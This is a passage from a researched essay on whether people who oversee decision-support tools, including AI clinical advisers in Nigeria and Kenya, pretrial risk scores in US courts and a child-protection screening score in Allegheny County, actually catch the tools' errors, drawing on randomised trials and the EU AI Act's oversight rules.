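When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, most of the difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example they print, a woman had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The AI's feedback to the health worker was to measure again, start or adjust treatment if the reading stayed high, and reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. A plan revised this way looks like better medicine to someone reading the note, but the physician who met the patient may have thought that she wanted help with her leg, or that she was unlikely to keep taking tablets for a condition she could not feel. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease.

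The academic physicians may still have been right. They had four years of postgraduate training and may have given more weight to the risk of a stroke ten years later. The laboratory tests cannot settle this because they covered other conditions. Blood pressure probably doesn't fully explain why the two groups disagreed. If it did, their estimates should have differed most on long-term harm, but those estimates were the closest.

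A more general reason for caution about the readers' verdict is that a reader can check whether a plan fits the note, but has much less chance of checking whether the note describes the patient accurately and completely. If the health worker never asked how long the fever had lasted, the answer is missing from the note, and neither the AI nor the reader has it. The health worker, the AI and the reader can then all arrive at the same wrong plan. The academic physicians in Kano were better placed than most reviewers because they also had the on-site physician's note and the test results.

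To test how much the gaps in the notes mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the rest of the plan, and ran the model again. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but better notes would have solved only part of the problem, because the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from what the physician chose.

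Revised notes can also look better to a reader when the patient's care has not changed. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), a study of AI advice on eye conditions, points out that busy clinicians often write down only the next step. When they see a comprehensive plan, they may add steps they already intended to take.

### Which suggestions the health workers followed

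The health workers also reviewed the model's suggestions, since they decided which ones to accept. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear.

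If we take the physician's plan as correct, these counts give rough versions of the catch rate and the false override rate. Health workers rejected 66% of the suggestions that led away from the plan (the catch rate) and 63% of those that led towards it (the false override rate). They therefore rejected most advice, and did so almost as often when it was good as when it was bad.

Health workers judged suggestions about prescriptions better than suggestions about laboratory tests. For prescriptions, they followed 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%, so they barely distinguished helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones. Perhaps they think harder about adding a drug than about ordering an extra test, which may seem harmless.

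Even if health workers had chosen perfectly which AI suggestions to follow, most of the problems would have remained. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) counted 3.7 differences per patient between the health worker's plan and the physician's in an earlier, preliminary analysis, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* The AI made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of these differences, and health workers followed it in 3%. They warn that the study took place outside malaria season and that the health workers knew nobody would carry out their plans.

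The World Bank's edition of the paper concludes that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion fits the on-site ratings and the test results, but it would be too harsh if the academic physicians were right about blood pressure.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, put a similar idea into everyday use. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by an internship. While an officer fills in the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it found no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave the plan unchanged.

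Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing that an AI was involved. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (between five and six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits). Their visits were also longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

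The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Agreement between pairs of raters was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

If reviewers preferred fuller notes, that alone could create a difference in ratings between the groups. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where reviewers depend most on what the clinician wrote down. The tool probably improved some histories by prompting the clinician to ask another question, but others may only have included an answer that the clinician would otherwise have remembered without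 writing down.

Penda also gave its clinicians a reason to clear the tool's alerts. In the first month, they left red alerts unresolved about as often as the comparison group, which couldn't see them. Penda then coached them and showed each one how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, against 40% in the comparison group, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Some of the drop in unresolved alerts must reflect better decisions, such as dropping an unnecessary antibiotic. But the tool reads only the record, so a clinician could also clear some alerts by typing in a missing detail.

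Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% according to the models' ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians'. The researchers suggest that this gap may be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which funded the study.

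The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, and patients' later behaviour can also mislead. Patients who the raters judged had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12%). They may have been content because they went home with a medicine.

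### Following the patients for two weeks

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues used the patient's condition as the main measure in their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after three days and again after 14. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

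Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the comparison group (2.0%). However, the mix of clinics differed between the groups, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before the adjustment, the AI group had slightly more failures.

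The records again looked better in the AI group. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a more favourable rating for a diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher in that group.

The simplest explanation for better records but similar outcomes is that failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. That reduction would be well worth having, because at four cents per patient the model would cost about $8 for each failure avoided. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

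Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A better plan for a cold therefore cannot improve the outcome much. And two weeks is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure, the kind of care that seems to have divided the physicians in Kano. In this trial, though, officers with the tool did not diagnose high blood pressure more often. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without the tool.

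Differences between versions of the tool explain less. Agweyu and colleagues call the 2025 version "almost identical", and both studies used GPT-4o, although the trial used a later release. A stronger model might have helped patients more, since GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best when the 2025 study appeared. But within the trial, both results came from the same tool, so a change of version cannot explain why outcomes were similar despite better records.

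The notes may also have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics for fever. They treated 42% of feverish patients correctly with AI and 46% without, though this comparison included only 315 patients. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gap comes from notes improving more than care and how much from the rarity of failures. Having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients on the same day, as in Kano, would help, but each of those patients would need a second consultation.

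### Reading the alerts

The same panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult issued a red alert. It rated 92% of the outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of language models on fever cases in Nigeria, cites an evaluation at 16 Kenyan clinics that found 7.8% of AI recommendations actively harmful. The share judged unsafe or harmful seems to depend on which outputs reviewers read and how they define harm.

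Clinical officers fully followed the advice in 20% of the red-alert cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases, which would be severe underreliance if the panel was right. However, the panel judged from the records and did not see the patients. An officer who ignored an alert about a missing examination may have done the examination without recording it. Some of the 716 responses that the panel called unjustified were probably reasonable, but the records don't show how many.

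A clinic that reviews only red alerts also cannot find the errors the tool missed. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found that raters saw a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final signal for the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final signal for treatment was green. Errors were more common after a red signal, so the colours were somewhat informative.

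The tool can help most when it prompts the clinician to examine the patient again. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Someone who read only the first version of the note would have seen the heart rate but not the murmur, which she found only after the alert.

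### Can clinicians learn from how patients fare?

Clinicians find out what happens to some of their patients, so they might notice when an AI's advice turns out badly and rely on it less. This would be a form of delayed validation, in which people check outputs after using them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this possibility in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, under conditions that should have made learning easy.

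In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered.

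They gave the treatment to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. They rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

The physicians' own prescribing had made the labels look true. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because the physicians gave the drug to more of them. A physician who noticed only who got better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and few people keep that count in their heads.

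That excuse is weaker for the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the right answer was zero. They had given the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left few untreated patients in that group for comparison.

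Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the system, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could justify their early prescriptions, but it justifies their effectiveness ratings less well, because they gave those after seeing all 60 results. The experiments had no group with labels from a human source, so they show that wrong labels influenced the physicians, but not whether an AI's labels influence them more than a person's would. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI.

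Learning whether to trust a tool is even harder in real clinics. In the Kenyan trial, each clinical officer saw an average of 91 patients, and treatment failed for about two of them. That is too few failures to learn from, even if both patients come back to the same officer. The nurses in the pilot study described earlier had feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

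Feedback did change behaviour at Penda. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The feedback may well have made the clinicians who saw it better at their jobs, but because it came from the AI and concerned their own mistakes, they could not use it to learn when the AI was wrong.

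To do that, a clinic would have to pool results from many clinicians and compare patients whose clinicians followed the advice with similar patients whose clinicians did not. If clinicians nearly always follow the advice, the second group will be too small for a useful comparison, as the group of untreated patients was in the second experiment.

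## Pretrial risk scores and the judges who may override them

It is hard to say how often a pretrial risk score is wrong, or how often a judge who overrides it is right, because courts have no way to learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers in Nairobi, by contrast, could phone patients after two weeks and ask how they were.

In the United States, a judge or similar official decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give that official a score meant to predict how the defendant will behave. One of the most prominent is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Dozens of jurisdictions use it. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using it, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's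 *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

### What the score shows and what the judge knows

The PSA turns nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history into points. It needs no interview and does not use race or gender. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for defendants with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. This formula is the same everywhere. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules, called the Decision Making Framework, to turn the results into a recommendation about bail and supervision, which the judge does not have to follow.

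The PSA is easier to inspect than most AI systems. Its formula is public and simple enough to work out by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, that most such tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA printout lists the nine inputs and the events in the defendant's record behind them, so a judge could compare these with court records and recalculate the score. That would catch a clerical error but would not show whether the defendant will come back to court.

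The judge needs to know the formula to do even the easy check. For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), Greiner, Halen and colleagues spoke to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the PSA produced it.

The Dane County commissioner, the official who makes the first decision, has much more information than the printout provides. The commissioner reads the charges and a sworn police statement about the arrest, and can look up the defendant's court record. A prosecutor describes the incident and the defendant's past. A public defender may point out that the defendant has a job, family or a settled home in the county. The defendant is in the room but seldom speaks. All this usually takes three to seven minutes.

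The PSA leaves out the details of the incident and the defendant's ties to the county, but considering them does not necessarily improve on its prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that a formula omits from noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The judge encounters both in the same few minutes, and a vivid detail in a police statement may seem informative without predicting anything.

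Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing for a man accused of throwing a woman to the floor, punching her and taking her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for release without payment. The official found it "a close call" and chose release, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The official used the score to settle a question that the other evidence had left open, which may be sensible but is not a check on the score.

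The commissioner has to hold the hearing anyway, so the court spends almost no extra time reviewing the score and saves almost no time by using it.

### A trial with 1,891 arrests

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County supplied the PSA printout at a random half of these hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In each case the commissioner chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

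The researchers worked out the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner did not see it. This table shows how often the commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation, based on counts in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
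| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The printout brought decisions closer to the recommendations in only about six cases in 100. It made some decisions stricter and others more lenient, so the share of defendants facing cash bail stayed at about a quarter, below the 36% for whom the PSA recommended it.

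To test whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if police arrest the defendant again. They count cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. This standard fits Wisconsin law poorly, because the law limits the amount of bail to what will make the defendant return to court. A commissioner who releases someone likely to return, but also likely to shoplift, may be following the law even if the study counts the decision as a mistake. The preprint also scores decisions against missed court dates, which fits the law better, and the printout made no clear difference there either.

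### Outcomes that the decision hides

Selective labels make either standard hard to apply. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants without bail, and police arrest 15 of them again. Those 15 releases were mistakes. But nobody knows how many of the other 25 defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the judge made between 15 and 40 mistakes.

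The 25 would not necessarily have behaved like the 75. The judge presumably required bail from the 25 because they seemed riskier, perhaps for reasons that no dataset records.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. In a hypothetical second group of 100 defendants, the judge sees the score and also releases 75. Police arrest 13 of them, so 62 stay out of trouble, compared with 60 in the first group. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If that number is 70, the first judge required unnecessary bail from ten people and the second from eight. If it is 80, the figures are 20 and 18. Either way, the second judge made two fewer mistakes of this kind and two fewer mistaken releases. The researchers can therefore measure how much difference the score made without knowing how many mistakes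 either judge made in total.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A defendant who hears an official cite the assessment aloud, as the man at the hearing above did, might conceivably behave differently, but the effect is probably small.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the PSA did not decide any cases. Suppose following the score would have meant releasing 65 people in the first group. The judge released 55 of them, of whom 47 stayed out of trouble and eight did not. The judge required bail from the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Even if all ten would have behaved well, following the score would have safely released only 57 people, three fewer than the judge did, so at least three more people would have faced unnecessary bail. The total number of mistakes from following the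 score could still be anything from four fewer than the judge's to 16 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such ranges from the real cases.

### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Seeing the PSA did not measurably improve the commissioners' decisions. The researchers found no significant change in mistaken releases, in unnecessary bail or in the total of the two.

The PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did, with no clear difference in releases followed by a new arrest. For non-white defendants, it would also have made more mistakes in total. The commissioners did better overall if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. When the researchers gave unnecessary bail less weight, the results were ambiguous, and no weighting they tried favoured the PSA.

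The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too would have required more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. Current models are far stronger, but in this test they would have only the same short list of facts.

These results come from interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which found larger shifts for some defendants. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly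 either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants scored as high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a lenient decision but not after a stricter one. If so, even perfect predictions would let commissioners change the outcome for only those defendants.

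In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) see this as a flaw in risk scores generally. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not whether intervening would help. Two defendants can have the same score even if bail would keep one out of trouble and make the other more likely to offend. So a judge who could confirm that a score was accurate would still not know whether to set bail.

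### Does overriding amount to checking?

Commissioners who saw the PSA departed from its recommendation 24% of the time, but most of those departures would probably have happened anyway, because commissioners who had not seen it made decisions that differed from it 30% of the time. The 24% is therefore weak evidence of careful checking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but by the trial's own counts the rate was 76%, and 70% was the rate of agreement among commissioners who had not seen it.

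If the commissioners had been checking the recommendations well, seeing them should have improved their decisions, because they would have rejected the wrong recommendations and followed the right ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at recommendations for bail and for release, and found no clear improvement with either.

A related trial in Utah suggests that much of the disagreement is about how strict to be. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers' arguments. They had less information beyond the score than the Dane County commissioners, and so less reason to depart from the recommendation, but they departed from it about twice as often. Based on the counts that Imai and colleagues give for 9,855 cases, when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges ordered cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation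 and 72% if they had. It is hard to believe that in 72% of these cases they had found something in the file that made the recommendation wrong. The Dane County commissioners mostly departed towards leniency, though different local rules for turning scores into recommendations may explain some of the contrast.

Seeing the PSA made the Utah judges more lenient. Whether that was an improvement depends on one's values. Generally, the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing the judges the PSA.

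Researchers can use later outcomes to check one kind of override, in which a judge releases a defendant against the PSA's recommendation. Among Utah defendants whose judges had seen the PSA, 15.9% of those released against its recommendation had a new arrest within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released in line with it. The PSA had therefore identified a somewhat riskier group. But 84% of that group had no new arrest, and those recommendations should not all be counted as wrong, because a defendant's good behaviour cannot disprove a moderately high estimate of risk the way a later biopsy can disprove a radiologist's reading of a mammogram. The catch rate and the false override rate have no clear meaning here unless someone first decides how much risk justifies bail.

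A judge can also override the score in the opposite direction, by setting bail for someone it would have released. If the defendant is then jailed, there is no outcome to check. A judge may well hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a jailed one who would not have. Judges who learned only from such experience would tend to become stricter.

This may have contributed to what happened in Kentucky, though habit is a simpler explanation. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 law there that made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges drifted back towards their earlier practice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later found that a sentencing score in Virginia also lost influence over time.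 When Virginia judges departed from the score, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, so an override can introduce bias as well as correct an error. Because a score's influence can fade, a court that measures its effect in the first few months may overestimate it.

Some judges override well. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations. They used the random assignment of cases to judges to deal with selective labels, the problem that pretrial misconduct can be observed only for defendants who are released. In their 2023 working paper, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The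 weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. These differences are only suggestive because the sample had just 62 judges. They fit the idea that information outside the score can improve a decision, but only if the judge knows which information matters.

Frequent overriding is therefore weak evidence that judges are checking the recommendations. To show that they are, a court would need to find that they override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The Dane County trial does not show this, and Angelova's study does not show it for most of its judges.

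Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Supporters of the PSA can point to Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which released more defendants without a rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. However, the county changed other policies at the same time, so the score may not have caused the result. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* says the PSA can contribute to better decisions when combined with professional judgment. The Dane County trial tested that combination and found no improvement, although a county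 where the score performs better might get a different result.

The review also finds no evidence that judges rely too much on these scores. On average, judges seem closer to the dermatologists who ignored most of an AI's advice than to the radiologists who followed invented grades. But averages can hide deference in close cases like the one Urban Milwaukee described, and even modest influence can burden defendants. In Dane County, the printout led commissioners to require cash from about 13 more of every 100 defendants with a score of 5, in a trial that found no overall reduction in new crime.

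### The duty of human oversight in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output and choose to disregard or override that output. They must also remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law. This category may include some of the generative tools judges now use for research. The PSA's points formula might be too simple to meet the Act's definition of AI.

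Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. A court preparing for the duty should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system.

The Act does not apply to Dane County, but the county's commissioners had much of what Article 14 requires. They had a printout showing the score's inputs, a public formula and full authority to disagree, which they often used. Seeing the score did not improve their decisions. Reminding them about automation bias would have done little to help, since they did not follow the score very closely and it did not predict very well. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to check whether overrides improve on the recommendations, though other parts of the Act require some monitoring of the system.

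The Act also requires institutions to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks (2026) points out in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that a court might assign this role to the judges who use the system. Banks considers judges' skills, duties, motivations and biases, concludes that the task is too big for them alone, and proposes another way to involve them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and argues for dedicated oversight bodies, partly because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. It also addresses the criticism that a human reviewer can lend legitimacy to a system that should not be in use. Ben Green has made this criticism of oversight policies more widely.

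The trials give this proposal considerable support. A commissioner who handles 20 to 40 arrestees in an afternoon cannot notice that people with high scores miss court almost as rarely as people with low ones. A commissioner also cannot tell from individual cases whether the printout improves decisions. Researchers needed a randomised trial and two years of follow-up to find that it did not. An oversight body could commission such a trial, compare judges' overrides with later outcomes and withdraw a score that does not help.

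There is also a strong case for keeping the judge responsible. In Dane County, the commissioners required less unnecessary bail than the PSA would have, perhaps because they heard facts the formula leaves out. Weighing a needless stay in jail against the chance of a crime is partly a matter of values, and the law gives judges the authority to do that in each case. They also have to answer for the result. A defendant in Dane County who cannot pay can ask a judge to review the bail decision as often as every 72 hours. A committee that monitors error rates cannot hear that defendant's side, and letting it tell judges when to follow a score would threaten their independence. Judges might also question a score less once a committee had approved it.

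Most of these arguments are about the decision on a defendant, while the case for an oversight body is about choosing and testing the tool. A court could leave the decision to the judge and give the choice and testing of the tool to the body, as long as the judge could still ignore the score and the body could withdraw the tool.

Dane County came close to this arrangement. Its justice council designed the trial with researchers from Harvard, while the commissioners kept full control of their decisions. But the county stopped randomizing before the final results were available. From 3 January 2020, it printed the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The summary of the final report is dated January 2024. The report's results suggest that the county could have kept withholding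 the printout from half of the hearings until then without measurable harm to defendants or the public.

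## Child-protection and welfare-fraud scores

The Dane County trial could not show how often commissioners overrode a wrong score, because one defendant's behaviour cannot prove a risk estimate wrong. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, made a closer test possible. For about a year and a half, staff at the county's child-protection hotline sometimes saw risk scores that differed from those its model should have produced. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the staff's decisions.

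### What the hotline staff could see

State law requires an investigation when a hotline report makes certain allegations, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given them a score from 1 to 20.

In the tool's first version, one model predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate. The screen displayed the highest score either model gave any child in the family. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, which meant a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate.

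The screeners had the caller's account of what was wrong and could look up hundreds of items of county data on the family, including criminal history and earlier reports. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners gathered this information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Checking the score therefore took little extra work. The tool did not explain its scores or show its inputs.

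The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zeros instead of real values. A parent's past involvement with the county could be missing from the calculation even though the screener could still see it in the records. Most of the errors were small.

### What they did when the score was wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 referrals that had a displayed score and left the staff a choice. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If they had just followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

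The investigations suggest these were good decisions. The county opened a case for services after more than half of its investigations in the first group, compared with 15% for the others. The investigators work in separate offices and do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff seemed less able to disregard scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory flag, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores below the highest range.

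Two years later, the same researchers published a stricter analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). It compared cases that should have received the same score and adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. The odds that staff would investigate were still about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was accurate.

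That result is odd, because a low score should not make anyone more likely to investigate. The likely explanation is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from other facts about the case, and families with long histories presumably lost the most points when the system replaced those histories with zeros. The affected cases were probably riskier than their correct scores suggested, and they were more likely to end in services when the county investigated.

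The screeners therefore only had to read the file and listen to the caller, as they had before the tool existed. They didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. The study shows that they did not follow the score blindly. The low scores may still have discouraged some investigations, and the higher risk of these families could hide that effect.

The evidence on inflated scores is even weaker. Only 41 referrals in the later analysis carried the flag by mistake, so the gap between 66% and 57% could easily be due to chance. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these referrals than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. Staff needed extra approval to reject a flag, which may have contributed. Having to type corrections similarly made Beck's online workers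 accept more wrong values.

We can roughly estimate a catch rate for the most serious omissions. Staff investigated about 77% of the cases that qualified for a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. Before the county had the tool, they investigated 65% of such cases, so much of the protection came from ordinary screening. The estimate also assumes that every case above the model's threshold should be investigated, which is a policy choice.

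None of the screeners' individual corrections revealed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed it, since a screener could have noticed a zero listed for a family with a long record. They add that a neat list of inputs might also have led screeners to stop opening the original records, which would have made omissions more likely.

Many of the screeners had learned to read those records before the tool arrived. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior staff who had worked without the scores. As the senior staff leave, the office may become worse at catching this kind of error. However, the closer match could also mean that the newer staff were better at using the scores.

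Other child-welfare workers seem to pay attention only to some scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) reports on transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to fit them. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and had no information about the family's situation. People who use scores this way are fairly safe from errors in them but gain little when the scores are right.

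The score had some influence in Allegheny. After its launch, staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the others, while the overall investigation rate changed little. The share of investigations that led to a new service case rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an old one rose from 11% to 16%.

### Overrides and racial disparities

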